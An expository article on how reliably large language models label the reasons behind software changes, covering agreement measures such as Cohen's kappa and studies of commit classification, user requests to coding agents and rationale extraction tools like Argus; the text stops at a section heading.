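# Large language models as annotators of human rationale: how reliable they are and where they diverge from human judgement

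## What it means to label a reason, and how agreement is measured

Rationale annotation means reading the record of a decision and labelling the reason behind it. Researchers do it to learn why programmers change code, why doctors switch a patient's drug, or which kind of reasoning a judge used. They used to read the records themselves or write keyword rules to do it for them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have increasingly used large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. How far to trust the resulting labels depends on what they are supposed to match and how researchers measure the match.

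A developer of OkHttp, an open-source library that Java programs use to communicate over the web, removed the code that supported ALPN, an extension through which a program tells a server which protocols it can use. The developer's description of the change, "Dropping ALPN support", didn't give a reason. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, found the reason in other documents linked to the change. A comment in the code mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. In two discussion threads, developers report that the call that sets up ALPN fails when several parts of a program use it at once, and that this crashes the program. In one thread they also weigh small workarounds to use until a repaired Android became widely available.

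Suppose a researcher wants to label this change with one of three reasons: bug fix, new feature or clean-up. Someone who has only the three-word message will probably pick clean-up, while someone who has opened the threads will pick bug fix. They disagree because they read different text, not because either was careless.

Most of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, which hosts OkHttp and many other projects. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a record of who made it and when, and usually a short message. Its diff is the set of lines it adds and removes. An issue is a thread where people report problems or suggest improvements. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, which its maintainers discuss and then merge or close.

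An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels. Annotators work from a codebook, a written list of labels with their definitions and, usually, rules for difficult cases. Sun and colleagues' codebook has a label "Need" for sentences about why a change was necessary, and one of its rules excludes sentences that only describe the situation in which a problem occurs. Two annotators separately applied the codebook to 2,602 sentences from the documents around 63 commits. After each batch, they met to resolve their disagreements and make the rules more precise. This process produces reference labels, the human labels that researchers later compare with a model's. The labelling, the meetings and the writing of reference summaries took about 83 hours, and saving that time is much of the appeal of using a model.

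### The parts of a rationale

Developers have taken the question "Why was the code written this way?" to mean what the code is for, why someone introduced a change, or why they did it one way and not another (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, 2022). For *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (2019), Al Safwan and Servant asked 20 developers to break rationale into components. Each interviewee first did this unaided, then saw a nine-part model drawn from the research literature and could add or remove parts. The interviewees proposed 18 additions. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 15 components, which they grouped into four themes.

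| Theme | Component | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Goal | What the developer wanted to achieve |
| | Need | Why that was necessary |
| | Benefits | What good it does |
| Design | Constraints | What limited the choice of solution |
| | Alternatives | Other solutions open to the developer |
| | Selected alternative | Why this solution won |
| | Dependency | Other changes that this one relies on |
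| Execution | Committer | Who made the change |
| | Time | Why it happened when it did |
| | Location | Which files or parts changed |
| | Modifications | The specific edits |
| | Explanation of modifications | How the new code works |
| Evaluation | Validation | How the edits achieve the goal |
| | Maturity stage | How finished the code is |
| | Side effects | What else the change may affect |

The researchers illustrate the components with an invented commit that adds sorting by price to a shop's product list. The goal is to sort by price, and the need is that a user asked for it. One alternative was bucket sort, which the developer rejected because it requires knowing the highest price in advance.

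Some interviewees questioned parts of the list. One thought goal and need were usually the same, three would have dropped alternatives, and one objected that validation concerns the code's correctness, not its rationale. The list combines everything the developers proposed, so a single commit should not be expected to have all 15 parts. Across the interviews and a survey of 24 more developers, the parts people recorded least often were alternatives, selected alternative, constraints and maturity stage.

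Sun and colleagues did not label all 15. Five need no annotator because the version-control system already records them (committer, time, location, modifications and their explanation). They also dropped benefits because their annotators could not reliably tell it from need. When people cannot tell two labels in a codebook apart, a model's score on the distinction will mean very little.

### Three things to check a label against

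The most direct way to check a labelled reason is to compare it with the decision-maker's own account. Researchers seldom have that account, and when they do, outsiders' labels match it only partly. Seven developers had labelled commits from their own projects by purpose, and two researchers relabelled the Java projects in that collection for *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (2021). The researchers' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.63 with the developers and 0.62 with each other. The developers tended to class added tests and deleted code as corrections, while the researchers classed both as improvements. The researchers could not determine whether the developers had mislabelled their own work, whether the two sets of guidelines differed, or whether they themselves knew the projects too little.

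The gap can be much wider. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five models label the same posts. Emotions differ from reasons, but an outsider has to infer both from someone's writing. Kappa between the outsiders' majority labels and the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On most emotions, the models agreed with the writers more than the human outsiders did. People's own accounts can also be flawed, since a developer who explains a change months later may give a tidier reason than the real one.

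Most studies rely on the judgement of outside human readers, because the original developers have moved on or number in the thousands. One or more researchers read the record, apply the codebook and treat their labels as the correct answers. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a study of how long code from AI coding agents lasts before someone modifies it, one author labelled 789 commits from a written guide, and three models received the same category definitions. When such a study reports that a model is 80% accurate, the model chose the same label as the human reader 80% of the time. The figure does not measure whether either of them identified the developer's reason. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) states that neither human nor machine judgement supplies an objective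 ground truth.

One can also check a label against the literal content of the text, but developers often don't write down their reasons. Sun and colleagues found a goal for 61 of their 63 commits but a need for only 34, even after reading the issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the changes developers make when they adapt reusable "skills" for AI agents, with 76.2% of the records stating an objective and 15.2% a necessity. For the 29 commits without a stated need, an annotator who keeps to the text should answer "not stated", while one who labels intent, meaning what the developer was trying to achieve whether or not anyone wrote it down, has to guess. Guesses tend to rely on surface cues, which are features that often accompany a label but don't define it, such as the word "fix"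 in a message. Even a guess that matches the developer's intent can be wrong by the text, and answering "not stated" doesn't help a researcher who wants the reason.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Whatever the comparison, the arithmetic is the same. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each decide whether 100 commits are bug fixes.

| | Ben: bug fix | Ben: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: bug fix** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
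| **Ana: not** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items with matching labels: (30 + 45) / 100 = 0.75. Some of that would happen even if neither had read a word. Ana uses "bug fix" 45% of the time and Ben 40%, so if they labelled at random at those rates they would both choose "bug fix" on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 of the commits, and both choose "not" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

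$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A negative kappa means that the annotators disagree more than chance would produce.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains how several measures related to kappa differ. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits ordered labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing.

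Other measures treat one annotator's labels as the reference. If Ana's labels are the reference and Ben is the model, precision is the fraction of Ben's "bug fix" labels that Ana also gave, 30 of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the fraction of Ana's "bug fix" labels that Ben also gave, 30 of 45, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71, and is low if either is low.

There is no settled threshold for adequate agreement. The researchers who relabelled the developers' commits called their 0.62 "substantial", following a verbal scale from 1977. Baltes and colleagues pass on Krippendorff's stricter advice for alpha, which is to discard data below 0.667, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and rely on data from 0.8 up. For two annotators and unordered labels, alpha comes out close to Cohen's kappa, so a result that counts as substantial on the 1977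 scale can fall below Krippendorff's cutoff for usable data.

### When nearly every item has the same label

Kappa can drop sharply while raw agreement stays the same. If Ana and Ben still disagreed on 25 commits, but agreed on "bug fix" only 3 times and on "not" 72 times, raw agreement would still be 0.75. Chance agreement would be 0.74, because both would answer "not" most of the time, and kappa would fall to 0.05.

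The same pattern appears in real data. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, an automatic rule separates edits that alter the structure of the code from those that alter only names, values or formatting. One author labelled 383 edits by hand without seeing the rule's output. The author and the rule agreed on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was 0.60 because most of the edits were structural. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which studies translated test questions for language models, gives a more extreme example. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 84% of items, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is steadier when one label dominates, was 0.88 on the same labels.

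Raw agreement would be a misleading substitute for kappa here. In the lopsided version of the example, an annotator who wrote "not" on all 100 commits without looking would agree with Ben on 87 of them, while Ana agrees with him on 75. Kappa for that annotator is exactly 0, which seems right. A low kappa on lopsided labels often means that the sample contains too few of the rare items to show whether anyone can recognise them.

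When a category has few examples, the sensible response is to label more of them. The first sample in the study of code survival had only 26 edits that the rule had marked as names-and-values changes, so the author labelled 70 more, mixed with structural edits to hide the rule's answer. The human label matched on 86.5% of the edits the rule marked as names-and-values changes and 94.7% of those it marked as structural. These two figures are more informative than the 93.7% or the 0.60.

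### What human disagreement does to a model's score

A kappa between a model and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on software specification design, two human reviewers separately made 852 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. They agreed on 89.6%, a kappa of 0.75. A single model verdict agreed with a reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average, a kappa of 0.74. By this measure, the model agrees with a reviewer about as well as the other reviewer does. Researchers have built formal tests for replacing annotators around comparisons of this sort.

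Human disagreement also limits the score. The two reviewers disagreed on 89 of the 852 judgements, and any verdict on those must contradict at least one of them, so no annotator could have averaged more than 94.8% agreement with the pair.

Agreement between human annotators is not a strict upper bound on a classifier's performance, although the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that it approximates one. Suppose two people choose between two labels, and each is correct 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), while a flawless annotator would agree with each of them on 90%. James also reports advice against treating human agreement as a hard ceiling. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority vote of nine model verdicts matched one reviewer on 92.4% of judgements, more often than the other reviewer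 did. Human errors still make such scores hard to interpret, because the flawless annotator's 90% doesn't by itself show whether the 10% disagreement comes from the model's mistakes or the humans'.

High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Over six rounds of labelling, the kappa between Sun and colleagues' two annotators rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The rise shows that the two had learned to apply the rules in the same way, which is reliability. Validity is whether the rules pick out the developers' actual reasons, and, as James notes, annotators can agree closely because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake on the same item, so Baltes and colleagues advise checking a sample against human experts even when a panel of models is nearly unanimous. Three models given only "Dropping ALPN support" might well agree perfectly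 that the reason was clean-up, when the change was actually made because Android was crashing.

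## Labelling the purpose of a commit or a request

In the simplest kind of rationale annotation, the annotator picks one purpose from a short list. For commits, the usual list is based on the software maintenance categories that Burton Swanson proposed in the 1970s. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* uses his three categories and adds a fourth, preventive, from an international maintenance standard. The examples below come from an imaginary online shop.

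| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing a defect | Stop the basket total from going negative after a refund |
| Perfective | Improving something that already works | Make the search page load faster |
| Adaptive | Adding new functionality or adapting to requirements | Let customers sort products by price |
| Preventive | Heading off future problems | Reject malformed dates before any have caused trouble |

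Definitions of these categories vary between studies. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, counted new features and documentation as perfective and used "adaptive" for upkeep of the environment, such as updating dependencies and configuration. Under that scheme the sorting feature would change category, so the "adaptive" percentages of the two studies are not comparable. A model's training text probably contains both conventions, so a prompt needs to define the categories as well as name them.

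### From a commit to a label

The researchers measured how long code in 215 projects lasted, and they also wanted to know why developers changed it. Rewriting a line to fix a bug suggests worse code than extending it to add a feature. They had 5,303 commits, too many to classify by hand, so they ran two kinds of classifier on all of them.

One was a set of keyword rules, the traditional method. Many projects follow the Conventional Commits format, in which the message opens with a type such as "fix:" or "feat:" (for a new feature). The rules first look for such a prefix, or one in square brackets, and translate it into one of the four categories. If a message has neither, the rules check it against 86 text patterns in a fixed order, starting with the corrective ones, and assign the category of the first match.

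The other classifiers were three language models from different developers: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. Each model received the whole commit message, the list of changed files and the diff. If a diff exceeded 200,000 characters, the researchers kept only its first and last 100,000. The prompt defined the four categories and asked for the single dominant purpose of the commit, weighing each change by its scope and size. Each model reasoned before answering. Labelling all 5,303 commits with all three models cost about $47, less than a cent per commit.

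One commit in the data shows how keyword rules and language models can disagree. Its message is "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", and it only restyles 128 lines that Devin, an autonomous coding agent, had written. In 111 of the 128 changes, only names, values or formatting differ. The keyword rules labelled the commit corrective because its message contains "fix:", while two of the three models labelled it perfective.

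Both corrective and perfective are defensible labels. The commit made the project's failing automated checks pass, but nothing was wrong with what the program did. The instruction to weigh changes by size favours perfective, because the entire diff is restyling, while an annotator who goes by what prompted the commit could fairly choose corrective.

With three labels per commit, the researchers still needed a way to settle on one. They tried three:

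- In a majority vote, the label that at least two models chose wins. In 37 commits all three differed, and the vote stayed undecided.
- In a weighted vote, a model counts for more if it agrees better with human labels. The researchers set the weights on nine tenths of the human-labelled commits and applied them to the remaining tenth, in rotation, so that no commit's own human label influenced its score.
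- Dawid-Skene aggregation, a statistical method from 1979, needs no human labels. It estimates how often each model mistakes one category for another from the pattern of agreement among the models, uses those error rates to work out the most probable label for each commit, then re-estimates the error rates from the new labels, and repeats until nothing changes.

### How well the labels match human ones

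The study's first author assigned the reference labels, following a written guide and without seeing any classifier's output. Of the 789 commits labelled, 618 are in the final set of 5,303. Most of the others dropped out because the researchers had sampled them with a cruder line-tracking method, which often recorded changes that had not happened.

The keyword rules reached a kappa of 0.38 against those 618 labels. The three models reached 0.69 to 0.71, and the three ways of combining them reached 0.71 to 0.72. Combining them barely helped because the models make many of the same mistakes. The rules and the models led to different conclusions about why developers modify Devin's code.

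The 0.38 applies to this set of rules and shouldn't be read as the limit of the method. The researchers note that Xia and Miller reported 0.94 on 100 commits for a classifier that applies rules first and uses a model for ambiguous commits. Still, rules of this kind fail in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Will It Survive?*, 280 of 456 observations from merge commits were classed as adaptive because their messages contain the word "merge". At one point, a pattern for "auth", as in authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents add to their commits, which raised the share of preventive changes to agent code to 29.7%.

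A second person labelled 100 of the commits and chose the same category as the first author for 76 of them, a kappa of 0.68. On the same 100, the models reached 0.63 to 0.65 with the first author and 0.70 to 0.75 with the second person, so they agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The researchers conclude that the models are close to the highest agreement that noisy human labels allow. If a model scored much higher against the first author, we couldn't tell from the score whether it was judging better or only reproducing that author's mistakes.

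The 76 commits on which both people agreed make a cleaner test. The models gave the same label for 84% to 87% of them, and the keyword rules for 57%. Some rough arithmetic helps to place these figures. Suppose that each person is right with probability $a$, that they err independently, and that errors fall evenly on the three wrong categories. They then agree with probability

$$a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{3} = 0.76$$

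which gives $a \approx 0.87$. Under these assumptions a third person of the same skill would match the shared label on about 86% of the 76 commits, which is almost exactly what the models managed. A flawless annotator would match about 99% of them, and would reach a kappa of roughly 0.8 with each person. Real errors are not independent, because a vague message misleads everyone who reads it, so the numbers are only a guide. They suggest that the models label commits about as well as one more careful person would, with some room left above that.

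The models tend to err in a particular direction. The table gives the share of commits in each category across the study's three groups of code (from people, from Devin, and from agents that a developer supervises), with each group weighted by its number of commits. The researchers weighted the human labels to match the full set.

| | Corrective | Perfective | Adaptive | Preventive | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
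| Human labels | 23% | 26% | 42% | 9% | – |
| Majority vote of the models | 23% | 23% | 50% | 5% | – |
| Keyword rules | 34% | 14% | 30% | 11% | 11% |

The models label about as many commits as bug fixes as people do, but they label too many adaptive, too few perfective, and only about half as many preventive. The shortage of perfective labels comes entirely from changes to human-written code, where people labelled 30% of commits perfective and the models labelled 23%. The models may overuse the adaptive label because almost any change "adapts to requirements" if one reads that part of the definition generously. The keyword rules instead over-count bug fixes. For 584 commits that the rules had labelled corrective, all three models agreed on adaptive or agreed on perfective. The reverse happened for 57 commits.

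### What the diff adds

Before language models, Levin and Yehudai trained classifiers on labelled commits and found that those using only the message did much worse on unfamiliar projects than those that also used the code change. Language models might be expected to need the code too, so the researchers ran the three models again on the 618 commits with only the message.

Removing the diff hardly changed the models' agreement with the human labels. Kappa went from 0.70 with the diff to 0.74 without it for DeepSeek, from 0.69 to 0.68 for gpt-oss, and from 0.71 to 0.70 for MiniMax. The models gave the same label both times for 85% to 88% of the commits, and seeing the diff brought the other labels no closer to the human ones overall.

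The obvious explanation is that the message already states the purpose. Developers write messages to tell colleagues what a commit is for, and many put the type in the first word. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) independently supports this, using 129 commits that Levin and Yehudai had labelled corrective, adaptive or perfective. Models that read only the message matched the human label 88% to 94% of the time. Agents that could run commands in a copy of the repository and look at any file or earlier version matched it 89% to 90% of the time, at a higher cost. The labels had not simply leaked into the training data, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched only 45% when given little more than the commit's identifier, less than it would have scored by always answering "corrective".

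The same numbers would appear if models made little use of the code and relied on the developer's stated purpose even when the diff showed a different one. Härtel describes a commit that distinguishes the two explanations. Its message says that it removes spam and fixes "a list.size == 0". The diff replaces a check for whether a list has size zero with an equivalent call that checks whether the list is empty, and it changes some logging. These changes tidy the code without fixing a bug, but the human label was corrective. The agents, which could look at the code, recognised that the commit was not a bug fix, and the score counted this against them.

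Härtel reviewed all 15 commits on which at least two of the approaches contradicted the human label. In six, the evidence supported changing the label. In seven, the definitions allowed more than one answer, often because they don't say how to class a commit that only adds tests. One was impossible to settle, and in only one was the human label clearly right and the classifiers wrong. This is one person's judgement, and it covers only commits where the classifiers and the label conflicted, so mistakes that both made would not show up. Still, a model that read the code carefully could lose points when scored against these labels.

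It therefore matters what the human labellers in the larger study had in front of them. The researchers describe the task as "reading each commit" and say that the labellers had a guide and saw no classifier output, but they don't say whether the labellers opened the diff. If the labellers worked mostly from messages, models that read only messages would match them for that reason alone, and the test would show little about how much the code helps. If they studied the diffs and still agreed with message-only models, the first explanation becomes much stronger. In either case, an average over ordinary commits can't settle the matter, because the message and the code point to the same purpose in most of them.

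### Ten types and the developer's own label

The developer's prefix can also serve as the reference label, which replaces an outsider's judgement with the word of the person who made the change. For *CommitSuite*, a collection of 63,533 commits that follow the Conventional Commits format, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CommitSuite*, built a test of this kind from 1,160 commits, 116 for each of ten types:

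- feat (new features), fix (bug fixes) and perf (performance)
- style (readability), refactor (restructuring without a change in behaviour), docs and test
- ci (the automated checks that run on each change), build (the build system and dependencies) and chore (everything else)

They left out commits whose prefix did not fit the code change, so the test has fewer careless labels than the wild does.

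Six models from 2024 and 2025 chose the same type as the developer for 56% to 64% of the commits. Each type makes up a tenth of the test, so chance agreement is 10% and kappa is about 0.51 to 0.60, lower than the 0.7 for four purposes. An older classifier trained for the task got 47%. The models most often confused ci, build and chore with one another, and they often labelled perf, style and fix commits as refactorings. Wan and colleagues point out that "chore" depends on what a project regards as miscellaneous, which an outsider has little way of knowing.

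The developer gave the PHP commit from earlier the prefix "fix", but its edits match the definition of "style", and it was made because an automated check was failing. On such a commit, a label that differs from the developer's prefix is hard to call an error.

Wan and colleagues also gave four of the models a summary of which functions and classes each commit had changed. The effect on accuracy ranged from a one-point gain to a two-point loss. This result agrees with the message-only test, but it is weaker evidence on the value of code because it concerns extra structural information and not the diff itself.

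### What users ask coding agents to do

A growing number of requests are messages that developers type to AI coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 working sessions, containing more than 229,000 such messages, from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. They labelled each message with its main intent: create new code, refactor, debug, understand existing code, connect systems, work with git (the tool that records commits), test, or other. The labeller saw only the text of the message, not the conversation around it.

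Two of the researchers labelled 10 messages together to settle the codebook, then labelled 90 more separately and agreed on 68 (75.6%, kappa 0.709). After discussing their disagreements, they tested eleven models against the resulting 100 reference labels. Accuracy ranged from 59% for OLMo 3.1 32B to 76% for Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model that did better than GPT-5.4 (69%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (70%).

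Again the best model's score is about the same as the agreement between the two people, though this comparison is looser than the one for commits. Human agreement was measured between two people working alone, while the model was scored against labels that the same two people had discussed and corrected. Baumann and colleagues also tried two to four wordings of the prompt per model and reported the best. They used the same 100 messages to choose the wording and to score it, which slightly inflates every model's score. With 100 items the margin of error is about eight points, so the ranking near the top means very little.

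The Qwen model labelled the whole collection. The most common specific intent was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by git work (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). But the model labelled 31.5% of messages "other". Some of these labels must come from labelling messages in isolation. A message like "yes, the second option" has a definite purpose, which is clear from the earlier messages.

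For a different label, Baumann and colleagues did give the models the conversation up to that point. The label records whether a message pushes back against what the agent has just done, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it doesn't work. People found this easier than intent, agreeing on 88.9% of messages (a kappa of 0.83), but the models did worse on it than on intent. The best, GPT-5.4, reached 74%, and the much cheaper model that the researchers ended up using reached 67%. The two tasks differ in more than the amount of context, so this comparison alone isn't proof, but it fits the suspicion that models benefit less from surrounding material than people do.

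Baumann and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from their own labels. They recommend using the labels to find sessions worth reading, and checking them again before basing any analysis on them.

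## Finding the stated reason in project documents

A commit message usually shows whether a change fixes a bug or adds a feature, but it is much less likely to show why the developer needed the change. In the documents around 63 commits, Sun and colleagues found 86 sentences stating a need, including 39 in issues, 28 in pull requests and only 14 in commit messages. For 24 of the 34 commits with a stated need, the need appeared only outside the message. No message mentioned an alternative, meaning a solution that developers considered but didn't use.

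An annotator who wants the stated reason therefore has to read every document linked to a change and mark the sentences that give it. Issues that contain any rationale average 36 sentences, and about four in five of those sentences contain none.

### How well people agree on the sentences

In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) had three people label the commit messages of the Out-of-Memory Killer, a component of the Linux kernel that picks a program to shut down when a computer runs out of memory. The researchers expected reasons to be easy to find there because the Linux project urges developers to explain their motives in commit messages.

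The annotators could give a sentence one or more of three labels, or none. One commit, paraphrased here, gives the component its own limit on how often it may write to the system log:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Introduce a separate log limit for the Out-of-Memory Killer | Decision |
| At present all kernel messages share one limit | Supporting facts |
| The killer shouldn't be held to that limit just because some driver is flooding the log | Rationale |
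| This patch adds the separate limit | Decision |

Few commit messages are this clear. Over 366 commits, Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for decisions, 0.65 for supporting facts and 0.60 for rationale. The researchers annotated the commits in 18 batches, mostly of 20, and kappa for rationale ranged from 0.20 to 0.93 across batches. Practice doesn't explain the range, since the third and fourth batches both reached 0.93, while the ninth and tenth fell to 0.26 and 0.20.

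The annotators attributed their disagreements to the messages. Many were ambiguous or left the reason implicit, and most required technical knowledge of the kernel. Some of the writers were apparently not native English speakers, and the annotators couldn't always tell from the tense whether a sentence described the system before the change, which would make it a supporting fact, or after it, which would make it a decision. The researchers calculated kappa after meetings in which they had discussed the problem sentences, so three people working alone would probably have agreed less.

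Two of their labelling choices make rationale look common. A bare "fix" or "cleanup" counts as a rationale as well as a decision, and a sentence gets a label if any one of the three annotators assigned it. Under these rules, 98.9% of commits contain a rationale, and on average about 61% of a commit's sentences do. Only 49 of the 2,234 sentences are labelled as rationale alone. Sun and colleagues, who used a stricter rule for "need" and also read long discussion threads, found a need in about 3% of their sentences.

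The same team later scored each annotator against the union of all three annotators' labels (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025, *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software*). Precision was necessarily 100%, because the union includes everything each annotator marked. Recall for rationale was between 69% and 76%, so each annotator missed 24% to 31% of the sentences that at least one of the three had marked as rationale.

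A small neural network trained on the union labels reached 90% accuracy on rationale, against 83% to 86% for the individual annotators. The network learned to reproduce the combined labels, which no single annotator was trying to do, so its higher score doesn't show that it recognises reasons better than people do. The network also beat four larger pretrained models by at least 15 points, which is odd enough that the 90% needs confirming on other projects.

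### One line in a prompt

Reasons often appear without the words that usually introduce them. Dhaouadi and colleagues used a grammatical parser to look for phrases of cause, purpose or manner in 774 sentences that the annotators had labelled as both decision and rationale. The parser found one in only 41% of the sentences. In one sentence it missed, the reason given for a removal was that it "will make the code easier to read".

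They then asked GPT-3.5 to pick out the words in each sentence that expressed the decision and those that expressed the reason. At first the model paraphrased, or returned the whole sentence for both. The researchers added definitions, required exact words from the sentence, and allowed the answer "None" when a part was missing. The model then answered "None" for at least one part in 23 of 25 trial sentences. When they told the model that every sentence contains both a decision and a reason, the number fell to two.

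That line was true of these sentences because people had already selected them. In an ordinary issue thread it would be false, and a model that followed it would have to invent reasons. Even with the line, GPT-3.5 left a part empty for 247 of the 774 sentences. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones have the opposite fault, but the trial shows how much the wording of a request can change the number of reasons a model reports.

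### Argus

Sun and colleagues built a tool for the whole task, called Argus, which works in three steps:

1. A program collects the commit's message and diff and the linked issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments, and splits the text into sentences.
2. A model, OpenAI's o4-mini, labels each sentence as goal, need, alternatives or none of these. It does so three times, and the majority result stands.
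3. The model writes a short summary of each component from the sentences it has labelled.

The labelling prompt contains the definitions, the diff and two example commits. The researchers wrote it using 13 of their commits and tested it on the other 50. On the 13, adding labelled examples to the prompt left precision at 62%, while adding an explanation of each label raised it to 72%. Precision dropped to 51.4% on the other 50, so part of that gain was specific to the commits used to tune the prompt.

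| Component | Reference labels | Labels from Argus | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 110 | 137 | 105 | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 56 | 130 | 51 | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 10 | 52 | 8 | 15.4% | 80.0% |
| All | 176 | 319 | 164 | 51.4% | 93.2% |

A developer who wants to understand one old change can use Argus as a search tool. It marked 311 of 2,280 sentences, so the developer reads about a seventh of the text, discards roughly half of that, and misses about one relevant label in fifteen. The same output is badly wrong for a researcher who wants to count reasons. Argus reports 130 statements of need where the human annotators found 56, and it wrote a need for 9 of the 25 commits that had no stated need. Its overall precision is also higher than its precision for need, because goals are common and easy to identify.

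Most of the false needs describe real problems that the change didn't address. One thread linked to a commit in Spring Boot, a Java framework, reports that debug mode fails to log certain messages, but the commit only tidied the code and removed an unnecessary package. The model made a similar mistake with the OkHttp commit that dropped ALPN support. It labelled a workaround proposed by a developer in one of the commit's threads as an alternative, although the reply shows that the application already contained that workaround.

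In both cases the sentence sounds like a reason, but the model wrongly connects it to this change. It made these mistakes even though Sun and colleagues' prompt told it to use the surrounding sentences and to ignore problems unrelated to the code change. Threads about other changes were a minor cause, since only 12 of the 311 marked sentences came from them.

Some of the 155 false labels may be oversights by the human annotators, whose agreement with each other reached a kappa of at most 0.79. Such oversights can't account for most of the false needs, which outnumber all the needs the annotators found.

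Other work on discussion threads also reports many errors. *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs* (2024) describes DRMiner, which combines language models tuned for the task with hand-designed text features. On threads from three open-source projects, it reached an F1 of 65%, a 7% improvement over GPT-4.

### Changing the model

The researchers ran the same prompt on two later models that generally do better on programming tests. Recall hardly changed, at 93.2% for GPT-5.2 and 94.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but precision fell to 42.3% and 29.4% respectively, because the later models labelled many more sentences. Gemini 3 Flash produced 402 false labels, compared with 155 for o4-mini.

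Sun and colleagues suggest that a stronger reasoning model infers unstated reasons from technical remarks, whereas o4-mini followed the rules. Their follow-up experiment suggests that the prompt, which they had developed on o4-mini, mattered at least as much. When they rewrote it for GPT-5.2 with stricter exclusion rules, that model's false labels fell from 224 to 146 and its precision rose to 52.4%, level with o4-mini's. Gemini 3 Flash's precision improved much less, to 32.9%. Anyone who switches to a newer model has to measure precision again, because better general scores don't predict it.

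### What readers thought of the summaries

Twelve Java programmers rated Argus's summaries for commits they had not seen before. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reason for the change, and in 30 that it would save effort. They could see the commit message and the diff, but not the threads from which Argus took the reasons. They could therefore notice when a summary conflicted with the code, which one complained about, but not when it gave a plausible reason taken from a complaint about something else. Three asked for links to the sources, which Argus could supply because it records the sentences it labelled.

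The ratings therefore measure usefulness as the programmers perceived it. Two researchers compared the summaries with human-written references, on a scale where 5 means that the summary covers everything in the reference. Summaries of goals averaged 4.5, needs 3.5 and alternatives 2.1. The averages fall short of 5 partly because summaries of components missing from the reference got the lowest score.

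### Reasons for architecture decisions

Argus at least labels only sentences that somebody wrote. Other researchers have given models a decision and asked for the reasons behind it. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 decisions about the overall structure of a program, half from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. Each included a problem, a proposed solution and arguments for that solution. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, the problem and the solution without the arguments.

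The experts gave 1.98 arguments per decision on average and the models 4.55. Recall was 0.627 and precision 0.278, so for a typical decision a model repeated one of the expert's two arguments and added about three of its own. Because the models listed so many arguments, their precision would have been only about 0.44 even if they had found every expert argument.

Asking for advantages and disadvantages step by step lengthened the lists to an average of 5.8 arguments, which raised recall to 0.684 and lowered precision to 0.237. A team of five model agents, one of which reviewed the others' analysis, produced an average of 5.3 arguments and had the best recall, 0.715, with a precision of 0.267.

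The researchers also rated every argument themselves. Of the arguments from the basic prompt, 27% matched an expert's, 64% were "helpful", 5% were too vague to assess and 3% were misleading. The 64% is a share of all the arguments, not of the extra ones that matched no expert's, as the paper's abstract presents it. About 89% of the extra arguments were helpful. One misleading argument, from GPT-3.5, was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently. It left out the overhead of passing data between them.

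### Is an extra reason an error or a find?

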